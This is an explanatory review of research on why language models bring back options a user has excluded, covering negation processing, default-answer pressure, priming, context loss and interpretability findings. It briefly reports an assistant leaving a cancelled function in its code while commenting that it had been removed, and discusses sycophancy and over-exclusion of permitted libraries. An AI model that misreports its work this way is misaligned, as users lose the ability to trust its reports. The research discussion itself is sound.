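# Why Language Models Reintroduce Options a User Has Excluded

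## What counts as bringing back an excluded option

Users often tell a language model to leave something out, such as a word, a software library or a suggestion they have already tried, but sometimes the answer includes it anyway. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* described how ChatGPT kept using em dashes after users had told it not to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had to correct the assistant. In about 38% of those episodes, the assistant had violated something the developer had explicitly stated, whether a required step or a prohibition.

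An *exclusion* is a user's explicit statement that the assistant must not use, suggest or mention something. It is one kind of *negative constraint*, an instruction about what an answer must not contain. A *lapse* is an answer that uses or proposes the excluded thing while the exclusion still holds.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a program that summarises a table of sales, and adds "no pandas", ruling out a popular Python library for handling tables. The assistant uses Python's built-in `csv` module instead. Eight turns later the user asks for monthly totals, and the new code begins with `import pandas as pd`. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sorts the constraints that developers place on coding assistants into 78 types. One type is "forbidden libraries", with the example "Do not introduce pandas for this simple transformation."

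### Lapses and legitimate mentions

The import line counts as outright use, and a short program can detect it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the instruction files that developers write for coding assistants, describes one that reads the import statements in each source file and traces each statement to a project folder or an external package. The program reports a breach if a rule for that file forbids the target.

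A disguised variant is harder to catch. For example, the assistant could write `import modin.pandas as pd`. *Scale your pandas workflow by changing a single line of code* presents Modin as a drop-in replacement that runs existing pandas code unchanged. A checker that forbids only the pandas package would trace this import to Modin and allow it. A helper file that imports pandas for the program would have much the same effect. Whether the user would object depends on why they excluded pandas. Someone who dislikes pandas-style code would still be getting it, but someone who only found pandas slow may be pleased, since Modin spreads the work over several processor cores. If the user gave no reason, it seems fair to count the variant as a lapse, though judges could reasonably differ. Reading the exclusion too broadly is also a mistake. An assistant that now refuses every library for tables is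 showing *over-exclusion*, which means avoiding permitted things because they resemble the excluded one.

Sometimes the assistant leaves the excluded library out of its code but suggests it in the surrounding text. For example, it may write the program with `csv` and then list pandas among other ways to do the job. This is also a lapse, since the answer proposes the excluded library, but it is milder because the user's program still works as requested and the user only has to refuse again.

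Mentioning pandas is different from using it. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) counts a textual reference without the corresponding behaviour as legitimate, which is surely right for a library. This distinction doesn't apply to a forbidden word or punctuation mark, because writing it is using it. A mention can also wrongly suggest that an excluded option is gone. One program that Zhu reproduces still contains a function the user had cancelled, and the assistant wrote in a comment inside it that it "was removed as per the latest instruction". To tell whether a lapse occurred, a reader has to check the code itself rather than rely on what the assistant writes about it.

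Some mentions are useful. An assistant may confirm that the new version doesn't use pandas, or warn that the task can't be done without it. For example, if the sales data are in a file that stores a pandas table in Python's "pickle" format, a program needs pandas to load that file. The assistant respects the exclusion if it explains this and asks how to proceed, or if it openly advises the user to reconsider, but not if it imports pandas without telling the user.

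The user may also override the exclusion later. "Show me the pandas version for comparison" does so for that answer. It is less clear whether pasting in a colleague's pandas code and asking for "something like this" does too. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, separates explicit from implicit overriding. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides a guideline against swearing. A commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, ranks instructions of equal authority by putting explicit over implicit, then later over earlier. On that ordering, the direct request lifts the ban and the pasted code does not. Users can also rank their own requirements in advance, for instance by writing that they don't want pandas but that loading the old file matters more. For such pairs, Zhu and colleagues ask only whether the assistant upheld the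 higher-priority requirement.

### When the exclusion enters the conversation

In the running example, the user rules out pandas before the assistant has written anything. The exclusion could also appear in a project's instruction file, where it may apply to only part of the project. The rules in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* can name the folders they cover and the folders they exempt, so importing pandas in an exempt folder would not count as bringing back an excluded option.

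Often, though, the user objects to an option only after the model has used it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, distinguishes a correction, such as "forget that approach, try Y", from a rejection, such as "undo that". The latter discards one piece of work but doesn't make clear whether the user has ruled out the approach for good. If the model uses pandas again after such a remark, the user may be annoyed, but they probably hadn't said to exclude it. A rejection made midway also leaves the rejected code in the conversation, so every later answer follows text that already contains the unwanted name, perhaps many times.

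A model may also keep following a requirement after the user has withdrawn it. In Zhu's example, a user asks for an extra function called `audit_log` in every solution and later cancels the request, yet the assistant keeps defining it. Zhu calls this behavioural relapse, and *StateWise* (2026) treats it as a failure distinct from the gradual loss of instructions that still apply. A *relapse* also differs from a lapse, in which the model breaks a prohibition that is still in force.

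A message can be both a withdrawal and an exclusion. In Zhu's test scripts, the user cancels the earlier instruction by telling the assistant not to define the function any more. A user can also withdraw an exclusion. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of how models follow instructions over many turns, includes messages such as "Forget all constraints provided earlier." After a message like that, importing pandas is allowed, and an assistant that still treats it as forbidden has relapsed.

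### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently; *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and refines that list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* lets the computation at each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. A *feed-forward* part, also called a multilayer perceptron, then transforms the result at each position separately.

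After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. It then converts the logits z into probabilities, where the probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The system picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, each run can use only the model's trained weights and the text in the prompt. In a chat, this text, called the *context*, normally includes the earlier turns.

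If a user said "no pandas" eight turns ago and the assistant has just written `import`, those words can affect what comes next only through attention to that earlier turn. Their influence competes with that of everything else in the context and the tendencies learned in training. Once the model picks `pandas`, the token joins the context, and `as pd` becomes a very likely continuation.

Those tendencies come from several stages of training. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the next token across a large body of text. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. *Reinforcement learning* then makes highly rated answers more probable. The ratings may come from people who compare answers or from a program that checks, for example, whether code passes its tests. If the rating depends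 only on tests, a working program that uses pandas will usually get the same rating as one that doesn't, so training doesn't reward respecting the exclusion unless someone builds it into the rating.

Researchers have two common ways to examine this process inside the model. The *logit lens*, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, applies the model's final scoring step to a middle layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These readings are correlational, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions, and do not show that the model relies on what they reveal. *Activation patching*, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) classes as a causal intervention, copies an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another to test whether the output changes.

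### Rival explanations and what each predicts

A transcript that ends in `import pandas as pd` rarely shows why the assistant added the import. When Tang and colleagues assigned causes to their episodes, they put about 36% under a residual label for clear instructions that the assistant did not follow, and for another 27% they could not reliably identify a cause from the log. At least five explanations fit the running example.

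A negation such as "no" may have little effect on the model's computation. If so, "no pandas" works much like "pandas", and the instruction makes the model more likely to include them.

The model may also register the instruction but still give its *default answer*, the one it would most likely have produced had the user excluded nothing, because that answer is too strong. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) supports this explanation. It calls the popular view that models do not understand negation incomplete, since the same models reason well elsewhere, and proposes that the model's tendency to produce the expected word competes with a signal that suppresses it. It measures that tendency by *semantic pressure*, written P0, which is the probability that the model gives the excluded word when no exclusion is present. When P0 is high, the excluded word can remain likely even after suppression.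 For example, if an exclusion always lowers the excluded token's logit by 2 and leaves the other logits alone, it multiplies the token's odds by exp(−2), or about 0.14. A token with a P0 of 0.1 then drops to a probability of about 0.015, but one with a P0 of 0.9 drops only to about 0.55.

*Priming* is a rise in the probability of something because the prompt has named it. If priming is the cause, the user would have done better not to mention pandas, since the problem comes from naming it rather than from the model misreading "no". Priming is easy to mistake for misread negation because in both cases excluding something can make it more likely to appear.

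The exclusion may also have less effect as the conversation grows. Eight turns of code and questions separate it from the final request, and other instructions may have accumulated. Either the distance or the number of instructions could weaken its effect. In both cases, the fault would lie in how the model uses its context, not in how it handled the original sentence.

The last candidate is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek the approval of a user or grader at the expense of accuracy or of the task. It could cause lapses when something other than respecting the exclusion seems more likely to win approval. For example, a user who has excluded pandas might keep asking for a more impressive program, and pandas offers a quick way to add features. Otherwise, we might expect sycophancy to prevent lapses, since users dislike being ignored.

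| Explanation | When lapses should occur | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|
| Misread negation | Even with libraries the model would seldom choose | "No pandas" and "use pandas" lead to similar answers |
| Strong default | Mostly where P0 is high | The exclusion lowers the probability of every library, yet popular ones still get through |
| Priming | Wherever the prompt names the library | A neutral sentence about pandas also makes it more likely |
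| Lost or overloaded context | Late in a conversation, or among many other instructions | Lapses fall when the same exclusion stands alone, just before the request |
| Sycophancy | When the user presses for improvement or seems to favour pandas | Lapses stay rare over equally many neutral turns |

Several of these causes may operate at once, and some obvious tests cannot distinguish them. Changing "no pandas" to "use only the standard library" removes both the negation and the name, so misread negation and priming would explain an improvement equally well. Repeating the exclusion is more informative. It should help if the original instruction has lost its influence in a long context, but if priming is the cause, another mention should make the excluded option more likely to return.

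Any such test needs a baseline. *Don't Say It!* (2026) has models play a game of forbidden words, then describe the same target words with nothing forbidden, to measure how readily the forbidden words would appear anyway. Zhu uses a similar comparison to measure the effect of a single instruction. A is the probability that an answer complies when the instruction is present. B is A minus the same probability when neutral text of equal length replaces the instruction. For "no pandas", a low A with a positive B means the instruction helps but not enough, as we would expect if the model had a strong default. A low A with B near zero means the instruction has no detectable influence, as we would expect if the model had lost the exclusion. A negative B means the instruction backfires, and the neutral sentence about pandas can then help to distinguish priming from misread negation.

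*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) adds two checks for long conversations. The first is to have the model restate its constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. If it can restate them but still breaks them, forgetting is a poor explanation. However, the original text is still in the context, so this check shows only that the model can reproduce the constraints when asked. The second check compares turns in which the user just writes "Continue." with turns that demand something more novel or more elaborate. If the model lapses more often under the demanding messages over the same number of turns, this suggests that the pressure caused the extra lapses, not the length of the conversation. It doesn't prove sycophancy, because a request for more features could also make the model more likely to default to pandas.

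## How models process the word "not"

Models may reintroduce excluded options because they misread negation. Researchers have tested how models handle negation since at least 2019, but mostly with factual questions and unfinished sentences, not with users' instructions. Models still give many wrong answers on these tests. Recent studies of models' internal computations find that "not" usually pushes the answer in the right direction, but often too weakly.

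### Early tests

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave models sentences with a missing word, such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". BERT, an early model that fills gaps in a text, ranked "fly" first for both. For most of the data, the models' word rankings for a sentence and for its negation had a correlation above 0.85. Kassner and Schütze suspected that pretraining text contains too few negated sentences. When they trained BERT further to label simple artificial sentences as true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly, so it could learn negation when trained on a task that required it.

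The gap-filling test is hard to interpret because the model has to supply some word, and "Birds cannot" has many true endings, none of them obvious. People show a similar bias. *What BERT is not* (2019) describes a 1983 experiment in which volunteers' brain responses suggested that they still expected "bird" after "A robin is not a", although they presumably understood the sentence. In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) studied negation in context and reached a much more optimistic view of the models. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) added stricter controls, and several models that had seemed sensitive to negation failed.

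Larger models did not at first do better. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) reversed prompts from nine datasets, for example by changing "Generate the correct answer" to "Generate the incorrect answer". As models grew, up to 175 billion parameters, they improved on the original prompts and got worse on the reversed ones, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50%. A model that ignored the reversal would produce this pattern. If it chose the right answer 80% of the time, it would score 80% on the original prompts and 20% on the reversed ones. Three 13-year-olds beat the best method by about 31 percentage points on average. However, none of these prompts contains the word "not". They test whether a model will give a wrong answer on request, which probably runs against much of its training.

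*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) also found that larger models were less sensitive to negation, but the trend did not last. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) found that performance could fall as models grew and then rise again, and that newer model families and better prompting helped. The strongest models tested in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) generally handled negation well in reasoning problems. Exceptions included GPT-4o, which did no better than chance on three of the negated patterns when the prompt had no worked examples.

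### Repeating an answer under negation

The largest recent test, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), shows that the problem persists. The researchers paired questions with negated versions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They took the questions from six existing benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and negated each one with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A judge model rejected about 17% of the pairs, mostly because "never" had changed the meaning of the question, and 105,048 pairs remained.

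Kim, Koo and Lim pointed out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that a wrong answer to a negated question may just reflect missing knowledge. Yoon and colleagues therefore counted only cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly. They then checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated question. If the answer changed, they checked whether it was of the right type, such as another city, but did not require it to be true.

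| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation | New answers of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
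| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |

The figures for Llama and OLMo cover only the four text benchmarks, so they are not quite comparable with the rest. Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less, the opposite of what Jang and colleagues saw. Still, the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than the best open model.

Two patterns suggest how the failures arise. Models were more likely to repeat an answer they had originally given with high confidence, although the strength of this effect varied between models. If a model worked out the answer and then ruled it out, knowing the answer well should make it easier to exclude. Models also had favourite replies to negated questions of a given type. If a model usually names Paris when asked what is not a country's capital, it will be right for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of the 44 combinations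 of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could compare, models changed their original answer less often when it was also their favourite reply.

### How "not" reaches the answer

Yoon and colleagues then used activation patching to follow the effect of "not" through four of the open models. Their main analysis covers cases where Gemma 3 12B successfully changed its answer.

In layers 8 to 11, attention carries information about "not" to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, information from these and other words reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model begins its answer. The direct route from "not" to this position matters much less than the route from "the capital of". When the researchers replaced the information on the direct route with the corresponding information from a run without "not", the model's preference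 moved only 1.3% of the way back towards the original answer, compared with 21.9% for the route from "the capital of".

The word "not" changes the model's internal state at the last position in much the same direction whatever the question. The average cosine similarity with the mean change reaches 0.85, where 1 would mean identical directions. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it at layer 24, the original answer returned in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. Since the direction is similar for questions with different answers, it seems to act as a general cue to change the answer without specifying a replacement. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5 9B, where the same intervention raised the figure only from 1.1% to 11.6%, so this part of the account fits Gemma best.

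Three changes follow in the later layers. First, the model retrieves the original answer less strongly. Attention consists of many parallel units called *heads*, some of which normally use "Spain" to raise the score of "Madrid". Under negation, they use it less. In one head, the share of attention on such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.

Other heads attend more to "the capital of". They raise the scores of many cities without consistently raising one above the rest, which explains why a changed answer is nearly always of the right type. Some neurons in the feed-forward layers raise the score of a particular candidate, such as "Paris". They tend to raise the scores of similar candidates even when the original answer is different.

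To check that these parts affect the answer, Yoon and colleagues reset some of them to the values they had without "not". Resetting five heads moved the model's preference 21.4% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. Resetting 256 selected neurons moved it 24.7% of the way back, compared with 0.1% for random ones.

On this account, the model retrieves "Madrid" less strongly and promotes a city that it tends to give anyway, rather than reliably using "Madrid" to decide what to rule out. This often keeps the excluded city out of the answer, but it can fail if the retrieval remains too strong or if the promoted city is the one the question excludes.

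The failed cases support part of this explanation. In these cases, the head described above reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Yoon and colleagues also took 606 cases in which the model had repeated its answer and doubled the changes that negation had caused in the selected neurons. This fixed many of the failures, but the model still repeated its answer in 58.6% of them.

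A model's confidence in an answer helps to predict whether it will repeat that answer, but it is unclear whether confidence causes the repetition. If the model repeats confident answers because it retrieves them more strongly, the relevant heads should support the original answer more in failed cases than in successful ones. Yoon and colleagues found no evidence of this in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker in failed cases.

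### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, *Adaptive Logit Inversion Training* (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already causes in the model's logits and exaggerates it until another answer wins. For each pair of questions, the target logits for the first token of the answer are

z_target = z_original + β × (z_negated − z_original), with β ≥ 1.

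If β is 1, the target is what the model already produces for the negated question. To choose β, the method measures the model's confidence as m, the gap between the two highest logits on the original question. It then takes the smallest β for which some other token's logit exceeds that of the original top token by at least α × m. Yoon and colleagues set α to 1 and capped β at 20, so the target sometimes falls short of the full margin.

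For example, suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 on the original question and "Paris" comes second with 6, so m is 4. Under negation, "Madrid" falls to 8 and "Paris" rises to 7. The model has responded to "not", but "Madrid" still has the higher logit. In the target, "Paris" leads by 3β − 4. This lead must be at least 4, so β must be at least about 2.67. At that value, the target logits are about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had led by only 2 on the original question and "not" had caused the same changes, a β of about 1.33 would have been enough.

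The model then learns to match the target by minimising

L = KL(p_model ‖ p_target) + λ × L_original,

averaged over the training pairs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the negated question are from the target probabilities. The second term penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary questions, and λ, which sets the weight of that penalty, was 4.

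Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions. On new PopQA questions, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table compares ALiT with three standard methods on the five benchmarks not used in training. *Diversity* is one minus the share of the most common answer within each type of question.

| Training method | Answer changed under negation | New answers of the right type | Diversity |
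|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer without giving the model a replacement, and the model's new answer was often of the wrong type. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a supplied alternative to the original answer, had the same problem. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the supplied alternative. The model then gave answers of the right type, but relied on a few stock ones. ALiT avoided both problems and barely affected accuracy on the original questions.

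It is less clear how far ALiT removes the bias towards favourite answers. Yoon and colleagues report that, after ALiT, the model changed 67.1% of answers when the original was not the favourite and 40.2% when it was. Both figures are well below the overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0%, so the breakdown presumably weights the questions differently. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, rose only from 80.2% to 80.4%. IFEval covers many kinds of instruction, so the total could hide a gain on exclusions, but these results don't show that learning to answer negated questions makes a model better at respecting exclusions.

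### Responding to "not" and still getting it wrong

The word "not" may affect a model even when the model repeats an excluded answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly in six open models of about 7 billion parameters. The study used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt had one right answer, here "frog" and "dog". A model counted as correct on a prompt if it gave that prompt's right answer a higher logit than the other prompt's answer.

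The models were right on 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Zhou and colleagues also measured *sensitivity*, the share of pairs in which adding "not" raised the logit of "dog" relative to that of "frog", and found that it was between 95 and 98%. Suppose the logit of "frog" is 5 higher than that of "dog" on the positive prompt and 1 higher on the negated one. The model still gets the negated prompt wrong, but "not" has cut the odds of "frog" against "dog" by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. Sensitivity counts shifts of any size, so a high score doesn't mean the shifts were large.

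Zhou and colleagues argue that accuracy near 50% on negated prompts reflects a bias towards the positive answer rather than guessing between the two possible answers. When they tested versions of one model, OLMo 2, saved during pretraining, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and then partly recovered. Accuracy also depended on which answers they chose. When they averaged over several right and wrong answers for each prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53 and 64%, still far below that on positive ones.

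Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers was bringing back the association between "amphibian" and "frog". To test this, they disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that the last position could draw only on itself and on the first token, which carries no useful information. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model, to between 64 and 69%. In Mistral 7B it rose from 45.2% to 65.9%, and accuracy on positive prompts fell only slightly. The reported results use the layer that worked best for each model on these same prompts, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Even so, the result suggests that the models had often computed a better answer than the one they gave. *Semantic Gravity Wells* describes a similar competition in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B.

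### Construction and suppression

Zhou and colleagues also asked how a model gets from "not an amphibian" to "dog". It could raise the scores of all animals and then lower those of amphibians, which they call *suppression*. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new internal representation that directly raises the scores of mammals, which they call *construction*.

They found signs of both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the early layers, attention moves information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the internal state at that position whether the prompt was negated. Around layer 14, attention carries the result to the last position, and disabling attention there made the model much worse at negated prompts.

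Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of these middle layers to see which words it promoted. The output promoted "solid" after "not" and "gas", and "inland" after "not located near the ocean". A judge model identified words related to the negated concept among the ten most promoted in over 80% of the prompts, and words related to the original concept among the most suppressed in just over 30%. Later feed-forward layers turned the general idea into specific answers. For example, a prompt for operating systems that are not open source activated a component that promotes "Windows".

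Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that construction plays the larger role. The percentages are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a prompt counted if even one related word appeared in any of nine layers. The percentages also measure how often signs of each process appear, not how much each process contributes to the answer.

The Gemma results of Yoon and colleagues suggest a larger role for suppression. When they doubled the changes in the selected neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06, so the model was mostly moving away from the original answer rather than towards a new one. The difference may come from the questions. "Not a gas" suggests a liquid or a solid, but "not the capital of Spain" doesn't suggest any particular city. "No pandas" is probably in between, since it brings to mind a few other ways to handle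 tables without specifying one. If construction depends on an obvious opposite, exclusions that also name a replacement might be easier to respect, but neither study tests this.

### From negated questions to user exclusions

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" may have failed to process "not", or it may have treated the word as a mistake and answered the question the user more plausibly meant. Yoon and colleagues told the judge model that screened their questions not to reject any just for being unusual, so the benchmark contains many whose wording might also make a person ask what was meant. "No pandas" is an ordinary request, so there is less reason to treat "no" as a mistake.

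Zhou and colleagues used more natural-sounding prompts, but the models were only completing sentences. They were *base models*, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* makes the same distinction between understanding a negative instruction and complying with it. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) comes a little closer to testing real prohibitions. It found that open models often endorsed an action after being told that someone should not take it. But the models were still judging what another person should do, not following a restriction on their own answers.

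*Don't Say It!* tests exclusion more directly, because its prompts explicitly forbid certain words. On 194 Italian cards from the board game Taboo, Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words and their close relatives in 91.2% of its descriptions, compared with 34.0% when the prompt forbade nothing. The same model repeated its answer to 60.9% of the negated questions in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark. The two figures don't measure the same ability, since the tasks differ in language and in many other ways. But the improvement of 57 percentage points under the ban strongly suggests that the model can process a prohibition. Poor results on negated questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will ignore an exclusion.

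Reasoning before answering also helps. In the same game, gpt-oss-20b respected the ban in 97.4% of cases when it could reason first and in 72.2% when it could not. While reasoning, a model can restate the forbidden words, draft a description and check it. Zhou and colleagues read the logits immediately after the prompt, so their models could not do this. Yoon and colleagues do not report whether any of their models reasoned first, and their analysis of the mechanism traces how "not" affects an answer that starts right after the prompt. Both studies' results may therefore overstate how often an assistant that reasons would fail. They are more relevant to replies given without reasoning, and perhaps to the moment when an assistant has written `import` and must produce the next token.

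Models can still fail badly at real exclusions if their training has not covered them. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tested robot-control models on instructions such as "Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks." After fine-tuning on affirmative instructions alone, two of the three models succeeded on at most 12% of attempts at any task with a negated instruction, and the third on at most 52%. NegaAlign, a method that uses no demonstrations of negated instructions, raised the overall success rate to about 88%, almost the same as training on such demonstrations. Robot-control models are not chat assistants, but Kassner and Schütze found a similar pattern in BERT, which failed at negation after one kind of training and handled it well after another.

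A model must also work out what an exclusion covers. "Don't use pandas in the importer, but keep it for the charts" forbids the library only in the importer. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, showed two small models ten examples and then asked them to identify the words that a negation applied to. The better one, Qwen3-4B, copied the right words for 76.0% of the sentences, but got none right when it had to mark the same words with ones and zeros. This gap reflects the answer format more than comprehension, so a single test is not enough to judge a model's grasp of negation. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly studies whether models represent negation. It instead tests different wordings of an instruction, including direct negation and requests to avoid something, while keeping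 the forbidden target and the checker fixed. It finds that compliance varies with the wording.

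## How strong defaults override an exclusion

A model may respond correctly to "no" and still give the excluded answer, because training had already made that answer so likely. For example, a program that handles tables is already likely to start with `import pandas as pd`, and the instruction "no pandas" has to outweigh that tendency.

The semantic pressure P0 determines how far the exclusion must lower the excluded word's logit. If the other logits stay the same, bringing the word's probability down from P0 to some target q takes a reduction of

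s = ln(P0 / (1 − P0)) − ln(q / (1 − q)).

For a target of 1%, s is about 2.4 when P0 is 0.1, about 6.8 when P0 is 0.9 and about 11.5 when P0 is 0.999.

### Measuring the pull of the default

*Semantic Gravity Wells* tests this idea in the most detail. Shailesh Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each call for one expected word, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". Rana kept only prompts for which a judge model produced the expected word without being shown it, which removed prompts with several equally good answers. Each prompt told the model to reply with exactly one English word. A second version also told it not to use the expected word, and the model answered this version of each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers.

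Rana calculates P0 as

P0 = Σ P(t(v) | context) × P(end | context, t(v)),

where the sum runs over different ways of writing the word, such as "paris" and "Paris", with and without a space in front. Here t(v) is the sequence of tokens for one of these variants, and the second factor is the probability that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". For example, if two variants have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.15, and the word ends after each with probability 0.98, P0 is 0.85 × 0.98, or about 0.83.

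Lapses became more common as P0 rose:

| P0 | Prompts | Answers containing the excluded word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a logistic curve to the answers,

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

When P0 is 0, the curve predicts a lapse rate of σ(−2.95), or about 5%. The predicted rate rises to σ(−1.57), about 17%, at a P0 of 0.5 and to σ(−0.19), about 45%, at a P0 of 1. The curve matches the averages in the table well but predicts single prompts poorly, since prompts with similar P0 had very different lapse rates.

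The curve is also much flatter than it would be if the exclusion lowered the logit by a fixed amount. In that case, the model would almost never lapse when P0 was close to 0 and almost always lapse when P0 was close enough to 1. The strength of the exclusion must therefore vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

These rates probably overstate how often a model would reintroduce an excluded option in ordinary use. A model told not to say "beans" can only comply by giving a worse answer, because no other single word completes the idiom well. When a user rules out pandas, the assistant can usually do the job another way.

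### How much the exclusion suppresses the word

To see why the effect varies, Rana compared P0 with P1, the probability of the same word when the exclusion is present. A prompt counts as a failure if the word appears when the model always picks its most probable next token. By this measure, 624 prompts failed and 1,876 succeeded.

Among prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8, the exclusion lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average in successes but by only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because the word is unlikely to be the model's top choice unless P1 is high. If P0 is 0.95, a fall of 0.90 leaves P1 at 0.05, so the prompt will almost certainly count as a success.

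Among prompts with a P0 below 0.2, the exclusion raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average in the 62 failures. Rana acknowledges that the definition of a failure accounts for part of the overall gap, but argues that it doesn't account for this reversal. That seems doubtful, because a word that starts below 0.2 will rarely become the top choice unless its probability rises, so an increase among these failures is close to guaranteed. The existence of 62 such failures is more informative, since an exclusion that only ever suppressed the word should produce hardly any. Naming the word may have helped to bring it back, perhaps through contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to assign higher probability to any token already in the context. These failures were the exception, though, and Rana's averages imply almost no change in the word's probability across all 1,004 prompts in the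 group.

### The contest in the last layers

The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Using the logit lens, Rana found that the expected word had almost no probability before layer 22, with or without the exclusion. Failures and successes diverged in the remaining layers. For prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8, the exclusion lowered the final probability of the word's first token from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures, and from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes. Even in successes, the probability rose until about layer 25 before it fell.

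Rana also estimated how much each part of a layer added to the word's logit. In layer 27, for the same high-P0 prompts with the exclusion present, the feed-forward part added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The opposing effects therefore come mostly from the feed-forward parts, which promote the expected word, and attention, which works against it. Failures and successes differ more in the feed-forward parts than in attention.

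Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts to test whether the late layers cause the outcome, which these measurements don't show. For each layer, Rana ran the prompt with the exclusion but replaced that layer's internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the exclusion. Later layers could still get information about the exclusion from its place earlier in the prompt.

Replacing the state at layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect. In successes, the replacement raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 at layers 24 and 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. Replacing the state at layer 27 would make any model give the answer it would have given without the exclusion, because no later layer remains to apply the exclusion again. The jump between layers 25 and 26 is more informative. When Rana undid the exclusion's effect at layer 25, the last two layers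 mostly suppressed the word again, which suggests that they do much of the suppression.

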